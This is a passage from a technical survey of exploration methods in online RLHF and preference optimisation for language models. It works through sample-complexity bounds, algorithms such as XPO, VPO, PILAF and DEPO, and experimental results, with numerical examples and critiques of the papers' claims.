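$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\epsilon^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{B} + e^{-B}},$$

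where $B$ limits the size of the rewards. The guarantee needs no older dataset. It also depends on the number of features in the reward and not on the size of the language model, which Xiong and colleagues see as an advantage of learning a reward first.

The bound worsens as $B$ grows because it contains $\gamma^2$, and $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially with $B$. Here $\gamma$ is the factor $p(1-p)$ from APO's data matrix for two responses whose rewards differ by $B$. The table shows this effect for $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

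| $B$ | $1/\gamma$ | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 260,000 |
| 3 | 22 | 4.9 million |
| 5 | 150 | 230 million |

Logarithms also affect the total, because the theorem sets the number of rounds $N$ at the point where $N$ overtakes $d \log N$, which is 36 for $d = 10$. Each round needs $d/(\gamma^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons, or about 26,000 for $B = 1$, so the total is closer to 930,000. A reward with ten features is also far simpler than any reward model in use.

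### Relying on a broad dataset

The second version of the algorithm takes the second response from the reference policy instead of searching for an exploring policy. This is much simpler, but it needs an existing dataset that covers the difference between the best policy and the reference policy.

The new comparisons then improve this coverage. As the main policy approaches the best one, comparing its responses with those of the reference policy more directly measures the relevant difference, which is between the best policy and the reference policy. Suppose this difference is $(0,1)$ in the example above, where the uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. Another 96 comparisons in that direction would reduce the uncertainty to $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$.

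Without a broad dataset, this can fail. If the first reward estimate wrongly assigns a low reward to some kind of answer, the main policy avoids such answers. If the reference policy rarely produces them either, no comparison will correct the mistake.

The guarantee for this version has one error term that shrinks as each round gets larger and another that depends on coverage. Xiong and colleagues assume that the older dataset is about as large as the new one, citing Meta's Llama 2 project, which had 1.5 million older comparisons and 1.4 million new ones. But a large dataset can still have poor coverage. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured an average KL divergence of 456 between Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B, two chat models from the same family. One model's responses may therefore include hardly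 any that the other would write, and Ye and colleagues conclude that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough.

### Preferences that fit no single reward

A reward puts all responses in one order, so if A ranks above B and B above C, A must also rank above C. A group's preferences can break this rule even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, and no three reward values can reproduce this cycle.

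Ye and colleagues therefore drop the reward and work with a preference function, which gives the probability that one response beats another. The aim is no longer the highest reward but a policy that holds its own against any competitor. They define it through a game between two policies, in which the first tries to maximise and the second to minimise

$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

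The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy. In the cycle, a policy that always answers A loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always answers C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against every opponent.

The algorithm still uses a main policy and an exploring policy. The main policy is the equilibrium policy for the estimated preference function. The exploring policy is the one against which the main policy's win rate is most uncertain, given how well the estimated function fits past comparisons.

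Ye and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds some main policy is within $\epsilon$ of the equilibrium. If the KL penalty is negligible, $\epsilon = 0.1$ means winning at least 40% of comparisons against any competitor. $T$ must be at least twice a measure of how complex the set of possible preference functions is, and each round needs

$$m = \frac{18\,T\log(2T|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

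comparisons, where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of possible functions and $\delta$ sets the chance of failure. With 20 rounds, a million possible functions, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is 740,000 per round and about 15 million in total. The formula has no $\gamma$, because it measures errors in win probabilities instead of rewards. An exponential factor can still return through the complexity measure when the preferences do come from a linear reward.

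### Substitutes for the exploring policy

Nobody can carry out step 3 exactly for a language model. The uncertainty norm has a formula only for linear rewards, and searching over all possible policies is out of reach. Developers therefore make the exploring policy from a variant of the main one. Xiong and colleagues list three ways to do this:

- **Another checkpoint.** Anthropic, in an early project on its assistant Claude, paired models saved at different points in the same training run.
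- **Another temperature.** The Llama 2 developers also varied the sampling temperature.
- **Best-of-n.** The exploring policy is the main policy with best-of-$n$ sampling.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the main policy has a simple limit. Selection multiplies the probability of a response at percentile $q$ by about $nq^{n-1}$, as in the earlier analysis of best-of-N pairs. The average of $\log q$ for the best of $n$ draws is $-1/n$. The KL divergence is therefore at most

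$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 0.6 for $n = 4$, 1.2 for $n = 8$ and 3.2 for $n = 64$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a best-of-8 policy has a cost of only 0.12.

Best-of-n thus stays close to the main policy, as the algorithm requires, but it does not select for uncertainty. In the eight-response example it would pick A, whose score happens to be the most uncertain, but it would still pick A if all the reward models agreed on that score. The theorems cover a policy that maximises uncertainty, so they do not apply to best-of-n.

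In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use the best-of-8 version of the current model as one policy and the worst-of-8 version as the other. In practice, this is max–min pairing on a single pool of responses. Each policy stays close to the current model, but the contrast within the pair is very large. By the formula above, each policy's KL divergence from the current model is at most about 1.2, while the divergence from the best-of-8 policy to the worst-of-8 policy is about 18. The second figure assumes separate pools and responses that are individually rare.

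Dong and colleagues state that this choice has the same theoretical guarantee as the original algorithm. That would be true of two policies that jointly maximise uncertainty, but a wide score gap is not the same as uncertainty, as the pair A and H shows.

### The reference policy over several rounds

When training runs for several rounds, the developer has to decide whether to keep the reference policy fixed. Xiong and colleagues use the starting model as the reference throughout. The developers of Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, an open model from the same period, instead used the previous round's model.

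The choice changes what training aims for. Suppose the reward estimate stays the same and each round reaches its optimum. With a fixed reference, every round has the same solution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ up to normalisation. With an updated reference, each round multiplies in another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, and after $T$ rounds the policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

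This is the solution for a penalty of $\beta/T$. In the eight-response example with $\beta = 1$, a fixed reference gives A a probability of 41% in every round, while an updated reference gives it 79% after three rounds and more than 99% after ten. Each step stays close to the previous policy, but the steps add up, and the reward eventually outweighs the starting model. This drift is a problem if the reward model has errors that the policy can exploit. To update the reference and keep the same overall penalty, a developer would have to raise $\beta$ in proportion to the planned number of rounds.

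With a fixed reference, each round of training can still start from the latest model. Xiong and colleagues went back to the starting model in every round, but Dong and colleagues continued from the latest model while still measuring the KL penalty from the starting model. Continuing halved the training time, and they saw no loss in performance.

### Early results with several rounds

Xiong and colleagues first tested the version that relies on an older dataset, using a three-billion-parameter model. This version began with 25,000 older comparisons and collected 52,000 new ones over three rounds, taking the second response in each pair from the starting model. Offline DPO used 77,000 older comparisons, the same total. The average reward was 2.67 for the online version and 2.15 for offline DPO. GPT-4 preferred the online version's answer on 42 of 100 prompts and offline DPO's on 13, with 45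 ties.

New labels may explain less of this gain than the comparison with DPO suggests, because multi-step RSO reached 2.59 without them. The online model's answers also grew from an average of 161 tokens in the first round to 263 in the third, compared with 241 for DPO, so length bias may explain part of the gain.

In a larger test, Xiong and colleagues started from the Zephyr model before its preference training and used best-of-8 as the exploring policy. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 24.2%. The uncorrected rate was 30.5%, so part of the apparent progress again came from longer responses. Dong and colleagues list 13.1% for the model that Zephyr's developers trained with offline DPO.

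*RLHF Workflow* applied the method to Llama-3-8B in three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. It replaced human labellers with a reward model trained on public data.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2% | 5.6% | 7.69 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 22.4% | 8.17 |
| Three online rounds | 31.3% | 29.1% | 8.46 |
| Three online rounds, length penalty | 38.1% | 22.1% | – |

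The penalty in the last row subtracted 0.001 per character from each response's score before ranking, which shortened answers by about 40%. Scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard probably moved in opposite directions because only AlpacaEval corrected for length. On AlpacaEval, the choice of reward model mattered even more than the penalty. With UltraRM-13B, whose scores correlated more strongly with length, the win rate after three rounds was only 20.7%, below that of offline DPO.

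Ye and colleagues tested their version on the Zephyr starting model, using a best-of-4 tournament for the exploring policy. They trained the main policy with IPO, which replaces the DPO loss with a squared loss that sets a fixed target for the difference between the two responses. After three rounds, the main policy won 78% of comparisons against offline IPO and scored 17.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where offline IPO and offline DPO both scored about 9%. The 78% win rate comes from the same preference model that labelled the training data, so the AlpacaEval result is more independent.

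This gain may not come from dropping the reward, because the experiment did not include online training with a reward model. The best evidence for the preference function is its accuracy. With the same Llama-3-8B base model and training data, it chose the right answer on 94.8% of reasoning questions, compared with 87.8% for a Bradley–Terry reward model, and the two were within two percentage points in the other three categories. The preference function takes both responses as input together, which may help with reasoning even if no preferences form cycles.

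All of these models are weak by current standards, and the results mainly show that new responses and labels help. None of the three papers compared an exploring policy with two ordinary samples from the main policy under otherwise equal conditions.

### Tilting both policies

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, made that comparison. Their method tilts the current policy $\pi$ in two opposite directions, using its own implicit reward $\hat r$:

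$$\pi^+ \propto \pi\, e^{\hat r}, \qquad \pi^- \propto \pi\, e^{-\hat r}.$$

Since $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the first policy moves further from the reference policy and the second moves back towards it. PILAF samples one response from each tilted policy for half of the prompts, and both responses from $\pi$ for the other half.

The reason for this mixture lies in the gradient of the DPO loss. For two responses with a true reward gap $z^*$ and an implicit gap $z$, the gradient contains the difference $\sigma(z^*) - \sigma(z)$. The gradient of the true objective contains $z^* - z$ instead. When the two gaps are close,

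$$\sigma(z^*) - \sigma(z) \approx \frac{z^* - z}{2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}}.$$

DPO therefore gives too little weight to pairs with a wide implicit gap, but sampling can correct this. Drawing both responses from $\pi$ gives a pair density of $\pi(y_1)\pi(y_2)$. Drawing one response from each tilted policy multiplies this by $e^{z}$ or $e^{-z}$, depending on which response comes from which policy. Mixing the two methods in the right proportions samples each pair in proportion to $\pi(y_1)\pi(y_2)(2 + e^{z} + e^{-z})$. The last factor cancels the denominator, so each DPO step points approximately in the direction that most improves the true objective.

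The right proportions depend on sums over all responses, which nobody can compute. Feng and colleagues replace the sums with 1, which gives the even split, and argue that the error is small when $\beta$ is small. For the error to be small, the implicit rewards must also vary little. If they are normally distributed, the tilted policies should supply 56% of the pairs when the standard deviation is 0.5 and 73% when it is 1.

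PILAF also applies the tilt one token at a time. Let $h$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ be the policy's and the reference policy's scores for the possible next tokens (the logits). Then $\pi^+$ uses $(1+\beta)h - \beta h_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi^-$ uses $(1-\beta)h + \beta h_{\text{ref}}$. Suppose the policy gives one of two possible tokens a probability of 80% and the reference policy gives it 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tilted policies give it 82% and 78%. This small difference accumulates over a long response.

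Each tilted response requires running both the policy and the reference policy, so a pair takes three units of generation on average, compared with two for ordinary sampling and eight for best-of-8. The number of labels is the same.

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic-HH prompts, with a Skywork reward model as the labeller. In the iterative test, they collected new pairs once per round. They compared the methods in the second round because the policy still equals the reference in the first, which makes all tilted policies identical. In the online test, they collected new pairs at every step. The best-of-8 baseline used the implicit reward to pick the best and worst responses, which the labeller then compared. The objective in the table is the average reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence.

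| Sampling method | Iterative: reward | KL | Objective | Online: reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| Current and reference policy | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

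(For the third method's online objective, Feng and colleagues print −8.96, which does not match their own reward and KL divergence.)

PILAF achieved the best objective value in both tests. In the iterative test, it reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. In the online test, its advantage over ordinary sampling came almost entirely from a lower KL divergence, since the rewards were nearly equal. The third method resembles the version of Xiong and colleagues' algorithm that relies on a broad dataset, but it used a modified loss, so its results do not isolate the effect of sampling from the reference policy. Skywork both labelled the pairs and scored the policies, so the test does not rule out that PILAF is simply faster at learning what Skywork scores highly.

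In another online test, training began from a policy that had overfitted an older dataset. Ordinary sampling moved the policy quickly away from the reference, with diminishing gains in reward. With PILAF, the KL divergence fluctuated at first, but the final policy had a higher reward and a much lower divergence than with ordinary sampling.

### A game over disagreement

PILAF does not measure the reward model's uncertainty. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train a policy to seek it. They measure uncertainty as the variance of the win probabilities that an ensemble of preference models predicts. A language model can learn to raise this variance through reinforcement learning, so an ordinary training run can do the search that was infeasible in step 3.

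Two policies play a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other reacts. The Leader answers the prompt, and the Follower sees the prompt and the Leader's answer and writes an alternative. The Follower tries to maximise the variance and the Leader tries to minimise it, both with a KL penalty for moving away from their starting models. The Leader aims to give answers that leave the Follower little room to increase the variance, not to earn a high reward as the main policy does.

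Formenti and colleagues prove that the game has a unique solution and that a simple algorithm converges to it when the prompts and responses are few enough to list. The Follower's solution reweights its starting model by $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is four times the variance and $\tau$ is the weight of the Follower's penalty. In the experiments $\tau$ was 0.0005, so a reply with a variance of 0.04 would become $e^{240}$ times as likely relative to one with a variance of 0.01. The exact solution would nearly always give the single reply with the highest variance. Training for 500 steps ended far from this solution, so we can infer little from the theorem about the policies that training produced.

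The two policies and the five preference models were all built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a DeepSeek model acted as the judge in place of humans. On responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, the ensemble's average prediction agreed with this judge on 92% of the pairs in the lowest tenth by variance and 59% of those in the highest tenth. Training the two policies raised the average variance from 0.005 to 0.014. The next table compares the trained policies with the untrained ones. A comparison is contested if its variance would be in the top tenth for the untrained policies.

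| | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Contested comparisons | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Contested, and the ensemble picks the wrong response | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Contested, and clearly wrong | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| All comparisons on which the ensemble is wrong | 34.3% | 19.4% |

"Clearly wrong" means the judge preferred the other response with probability above 80%. The trained policies produced more than twice as many contested errors per comparison generated, but fewer errors overall.

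For a developer who pays for labels, the number of errors found per label matters more. The ensemble was wrong on about 30% of contested comparisons from the trained policies and about 44% of those from the untrained ones. Clear errors made up about 22% and 26%, respectively. A developer could therefore generate more pairs with the untrained policies, keep only the contested ones and find at least as many errors with the same number of labels. The game mainly reduces the number of pairs that must be generated, and generating pairs usually costs much less than human labelling.

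The experiments also show why a measure that works for selecting pairs can fail as a training target. Closeness of the average prediction to 50% was better than variance at identifying errors among existing pairs. But a Follower trained to maximise this closeness could copy the Leader's answer, since two identical responses always get a prediction of 50%. The predictions for such a pair have zero variance, so a Follower trained to maximise variance gains nothing by copying.

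Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models on the errors they found, so it is unknown whether these comparisons would improve an evaluator more than the same number of ordinary ones.

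## What the theoretical guarantees promise and assume

The theorem for the main and exploring policies is one of several results on how many comparisons a learner needs. Some researchers prove that a learner can fail unless it seeks out uncertain responses, while others prove that it can just act on its current best estimate. Both are right, because they measure different losses and their bounds contain very large constants. All the results depend on assumptions that language model training rarely meets.

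### What a guarantee measures

The simplest guarantee limits the gap $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$ between the best policy $\pi^*$ and the final policy $\hat\pi$, where $J$ is again the average true reward minus the KL penalty. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) aim for a guarantee of this form in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*.

Regret adds up the gaps of the policies $\pi_t$ from all $T$ rounds of learning:

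$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big].$$

Regret matters most when people use the model while it learns. It also matters for the final policy, because a policy picked from a random round has an average gap of $R(T)/T$. Ignoring constants, this gap falls to 0.01 after 10,000 rounds if regret is $\sqrt{T}$, and after about 650 rounds if regret is $\log T$.

In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) measures only whether the learned reward ranks the best response first. The loss is the true reward of the best response minus that of the response the learner ranks highest.

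These losses can differ a lot. Suppose the scores in the eight-response example are the true rewards, the reference policy gives each response the same probability, and $\beta = 1$. If the learner estimates B's reward as 1.4 instead of 1.9, A still ranks first, so the top-response loss is zero, but $J$ is 0.02 below its maximum. If the learner estimates B's reward as 2.5, B ranks first and the top-response loss is 0.5, but $J$ is only 0.04 below its maximum.

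### Optimism without confidence intervals

Optimism is a standard principle for learning by trial and error. When several reward functions fit the data, the learner acts on one under which it could do well. If that function is wrong, the new data correct it. The usual method adds a confidence width to each estimated reward, but these widths are extremely difficult to compute for a large neural network.

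Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid the widths. Their method, VPO, fits the reward by maximising

$$\ell(r) + \alpha\,\max_\pi J_r(\pi),$$

where $\ell(r)$ is the log-likelihood of the comparisons and $J_r$ is the usual objective with $r$ as the reward. The second term favours rewards under which some policy would score highly, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

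Adding a constant to every reward would increase the second term without affecting the fit. VPO therefore requires the average reward under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ to be zero. This also makes the second term easy to compute. As in the derivation of DPO, $r$ minus the implicit reward of its optimal policy $\pi_r$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response, so this difference has the same average under any policy. Under $\pi_r$ the average is the highest possible value of $J_r$, and under $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ the reward part is zero. Hence

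$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

VPO is therefore DPO with one extra term, which lowers the probability of the calibration policy's responses. This raises the probability of other responses, including some that nobody has compared.

Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, adds the same kind of term but uses the reference policy for calibration. It also samples one response in each pair from the reference policy, while VPO samples both from the current policy. A third method from the same period, SELM, has a similar bonus but was published without a bound on the number of comparisons.

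To show that exploration can be necessary, Xie and colleagues study online DPO, which samples both responses from the current policy and has no bonus. Their example has only two possible responses, and the reference policy almost never gives the better one. If $\beta$ is below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy in the first

$$\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

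rounds has a gap of at least 1/8. With $\beta = 0.01$ this is about 134,000 rounds, but with $\beta = 0.05$ it is only six. The result is therefore a warning about very small penalties combined with a reference policy that hardly ever gives the right answer.

Cen and colleagues prove a regret bound for VPO that grows as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds when the reward is linear in known features. The bound also includes the factor $e^{2C + C/\beta}$, where $C$ limits the size of the reward weights. For $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 160,000. With ten features and the reference policy used for calibration, the bound would guarantee an average regret of 0.1 only after about 26 trillion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

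### When optimism compares the wrong responses

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that the exponential factor for VPO can come from the algorithm itself and not just from the proof. Their example has no prompts and three possible responses. Response $a_0$ has reward 1, while $a_1$ and $a_2$ have reward 0. The reference policy and the first policy give each response one third of the time. In the simplest version, the calibration policy always gives $a_0$.

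1. VPO samples two responses in the first round. With probability 4/9, neither is $a_0$.
2. The data then contain no information about how $a_0$ compares with the others. The optimistic fit gives $a_0$ a reward of 0 and the better-looking of $a_1$ and $a_2$ the maximum reward $r_{\max}$.
3. The new policy gives $a_0$ with a probability of at most $1/(2 + e^{r_{\max}/\beta})$. For $r_{\max}/\beta = 10$, this is about 1 in 22,000.
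4. The next comparison is almost certainly between $a_1$ and $a_2$ again, so the fit and the policy hardly change.

With probability at least $4/(9e)$, or about 16%, this continues for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, about 11,000 here. Each policy after the first has a gap of at least 1/2, so the regret reaches about 5,500. The value of $\alpha$ makes no difference. VPO favours $a_1$ and $a_2$ because their advantage over $a_0$ is uncertain, but comparing them with each other cannot reduce that uncertainty.

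The example requires a calibration policy that gives $a_0$ more than half the time. This rules out calibrating with the reference policy, which is the natural choice and the one Cen and colleagues made in their simulations.

A simple fix is to compare each response from the current policy with one from the calibration policy. XPO samples this way, using the reference policy for calibration. Li and Yan give a second example in which this also fails. The rewards are 0 for $a_0$, $r_{\max}$ for $a_1$ and $r_{\max} - 2$ for $a_2$. The reference policy generates $a_1$ and $a_2$ with a probability of only $1/\kappa$ each, and $a_0$ otherwise.

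Suppose $\kappa = 10{,}000$, $r_{\max} = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The reference policy nearly always returns $a_0$, and the other two responses, $a_1$ and $a_2$, each beat it more than 99.9% of the time. A learner whose data contain only such wins gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ the same maximum reward and chooses between them at random, which loses about 0.93 units of value per round. A direct comparison of the two would favour $a_1$ with 88% probability, but the learner does not make one. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, this continues for the smaller of $\kappa$ and $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}}$ rounds, which is 10,000 here.

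Their remedy is to compare a response from $\pi_{t-1}$ with one from $\pi_t$ in round $t$, and then use $\pi_t$ as the calibration policy in the next fit. In the first example, a policy that favours $a_1$ and $a_2$ becomes the standard of comparison, which makes $a_0$ the uncertain response, so the learner tries it. In the second, the policies soon concentrate on $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the learner compares these two directly.

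The regret of this method grows at most in proportion to

$$\kappa^{\beta}\, T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)},$$

times a polynomial in the number of responses, $r_{\max}$ and $\log T$. Here $\kappa$ measures how far the reference policy neglects responses that people clearly prefer. The exponent of $T$ is 0.52 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.67 for $\beta = 1$, so the growth is slower than linear but faster than $\sqrt{T}$. In return, no factor is exponential in $r_{\max}/\beta$, and $\kappa = 10{,}000$ contributes only a factor of 2.5 at $\beta = 0.1$. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factor always requires a slower rate in $T$.

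The proof covers only problems without prompts, and one term in the bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses. With 100 possible responses, that term exceeds the worst possible loss of reward for about the first 100 million rounds. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token responses. The result is better evidence for comparing successive policies than for any particular number of comparisons.

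### A bonus based on past comparisons

The bonuses in VPO and XPO do not account for which responses the data already cover. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) add this information with DEPO, the method in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. DEPO computes the same uncertainty norm as APO, $\lVert z\rVert_{V^{-1}}$, but uses it in the training objective instead of to pick pairs. The features come from a frozen language model's last layer, averaged over the response and reduced to 512 dimensions.

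Zhang and colleagues' theorem bounds a fourth kind of loss, the win probability that the learner loses by not using the best policy. For $d$ features, the part of the bound that comes from exploration normally grows as $d\sqrt{T}$. If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space to at least a degree $g$, it grows as $\sqrt{dT/g}$ plus a term that does not depend on $T$. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the second expression is never smaller than the first, although the paper presents it as a possible improvement. This is because the paper assumes that feature differences have a length of at most 1, so the average squared lengths in the $d$ directions add up to at most 1 and $g$ cannot exceed $1/d$.

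In the experiments, a fixed reward model labelled the pairs for Llama-3-8B, and test cases labelled pairs of programs for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. POPO is an earlier method that uses the same bonus as DEPO but without the uncertainty. The table gives percentages after three rounds.

| Test | DPO | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 | 41.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 | 78.4 |
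| Win rate on prompts like those in training | 72.5 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 57.6 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 14.5 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 8.7 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.7 |

DEPO is ahead on most tests, but it is hard to see how the uncertainty could cause this. In the objective that Zhang and colleagues actually train with, a pair's uncertainty $b$ appears only inside a logistic function, $\sigma(u + b)$, where $u$ is an implicit reward, so it affects training only through the function's slope. They scale $b$ to about 0.02 for a typical pair, which changes the slope by at most 2%. The uncertainty could have a noticeable effect only for pairs where it is far larger than usual.

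Another of their tests supports Li and Yan's argument against a fixed comparison policy. When both responses came from the current policy, DEPO reached an average reward of 0.21 after three rounds. When one came from the previous policy and the other from the reference policy, it reached −2.63.

### Learning without deliberate exploration

The greedy learner in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has no bonus. In each round, it samples one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, adds the verdict to the data, refits the reward by maximum likelihood and switches to the policy that is optimal for the new estimate. "Greedy" refers to trusting the estimate, since the policy still samples at random. For a reward between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of the order of

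$$e^{1/\beta}\, d\, \log T,$$

where $d$ now measures the complexity of the set of possible rewards.

Two effects of the KL penalty make this possible. The first is that it keeps the best policy for any reward close to the reference policy. The two policies' probabilities for any response differ by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. Sampling from the reference policy can therefore produce every response that the best policy could give, though perhaps rarely.

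The second effect is that small errors in the reward cost very little. Without a penalty, a tiny error can switch the policy from one response to another. With it, the policy changes smoothly, and its value is flat near the maximum. Wu and colleagues use the inequality

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big],$$

where the average runs over responses from a policy between the two. The squared error falls roughly as $1/t$ after $t$ comparisons, and the sum of $1/t$ over $T$ rounds is about $\log T$. A loss proportional to the error itself would fall only as $1/\sqrt{t}$ and add up to $\sqrt{T}$.

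A similar bound holds for preferences that fit no single reward. The number of comparisons it requires grows as $1/\epsilon$, which improves on the $1/\epsilon^2$ growth in the guarantee from Ye and colleagues.

In a simulation with six responses and $\beta = 1$, the greedy learner's regret was only slightly higher than that of optimistic methods. But $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 2.7 at this $\beta$, so the simulation does not test large values of $e^{1/\beta}$, where exploration should matter most.

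Kang proves a stronger result for the top-response loss: its total stays below a fixed number, however many rounds learning continues. The proof assumes that the best response beats every other by some minimum margin. Under this assumption, a reward that ranks the wrong response first fits the data noticeably worse than the true reward. The chance that it still has the highest likelihood falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and exponentially falling terms have a finite sum. For a fixed dataset from the reference policy, the expected loss also falls exponentially.

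The margin must hold for every reward the learner considers, which is a severe restriction. If one of these rewards is changed gradually into another with a different best response, two responses must tie for best along the way, which the margin forbids. So if the set of rewards allows gradual changes, as it does for a neural network with freely adjustable weights, all its members must already agree on the best response, and the learner has nothing left to learn. The theorem is informative only for sets that consist of separate pieces, such as a finite list of rewards.

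Kang acknowledges that the simulation breaks this condition, because the learner could choose a reward that ties all six responses. The total loss still levelled off after about 100 rounds, so the condition may be stronger than necessary. Under the simulation's true reward, though, the best response to every prompt scored at least 0.27 higher than the next best.

The top-response loss suits a developer who uses the reward model to select a single answer. It is less informative about a chat model that samples its answers, because that model's probabilities must also be right.

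### Why the results do not contradict each other

Wu and colleagues hold $\beta$ fixed and let the number of rounds grow. The negative results hold only up to a number of rounds that grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks. The table compares the two for $r_{\max} = 1$.

| $\beta$ | Rounds for which online DPO can fail | Rounds for which VPO can fail | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
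| 0.1 | – | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 240 million | 490 million |
| 0.02 | 260 | $2.6\times10^{21}$ | $5.2\times10^{21}$ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | $1.3\times10^{43}$ | $2.7\times10^{43}$ |

In every row, the factor in the greedy bound is larger than the number of rounds for which the other methods can fail. A learner could therefore lose value in all of those rounds and still satisfy a bound of this size. Logarithmic growth describes the rounds after that. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = 10$, the greedy bound exceeds the most that the learner could lose in the first 110,000 rounds, even when constants and logarithms are left out of the bound.

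Kang's fixed limit also contains an exponential factor. If no reward exceeds $B$ in absolute value, the limit for pairs grows in proportion to $e^{8B/\beta}$, a factor of about $2\times10^{17}$ when $B = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

The algorithms differ too. The greedy learner would do well in Li and Yan's first example, because the reference policy supplies $a_0$ for a third of the comparisons. It would struggle in the second, where nearly all comparisons are with the same bad response. Wu and colleagues exclude that example by assuming rewards between 0 and 1, which means no response beats another more than 73% of the time. In the eight-response example, the rewards have a range of 5, and the factor would become at least $e^{5/\beta}$.

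Small penalties are common in practice. Li and Yan note that InstructGPT worked best with a $\beta$ of about 0.01 to 0.02, and many of the DPO experiments described earlier used 0.01 or 0.1. At these values, the exponential bounds are all too large to be useful estimates of how many comparisons are needed. Greedy learning can still work well with far fewer comparisons than the bounds require if the reference policy gives good responses often enough for the learner to find them. Otherwise, the developer needs exploration or better starting data.

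### Where training departs from the assumptions

**The preference model.** Most of these theorems assume the Bradley–Terry model. Wills and colleagues (October 2026) measure how far real preferences can depart from it. The log-odds of a preference are the logarithm of the probability that one response wins divided by the probability that it loses. Under the Bradley–Terry model they equal the reward difference, so for any three responses

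$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1) = 0,$$

where $f$ stands for the log-odds. Cyclic preferences break this rule, but preferences with a consistent order can break it too. If people prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time each, both log-odds are 1, and they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, the sum is 1 instead of 0.

Wills and colleagues call the average square of this sum the triangle-curl. When it is 1, the best possible Bradley–Terry fit can have a loss up to 0.042 above the ideal, and the excess is at least 0.0017 if all real and predicted probabilities stay between 10% and 90%. A larger network or more data cannot remove this excess. A permanent error in the reward can leave a lasting gap in the policy, and regret then grows in proportion to $T$. Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the Bradley–Terry model,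 but this changes the goal to an equilibrium between policies.

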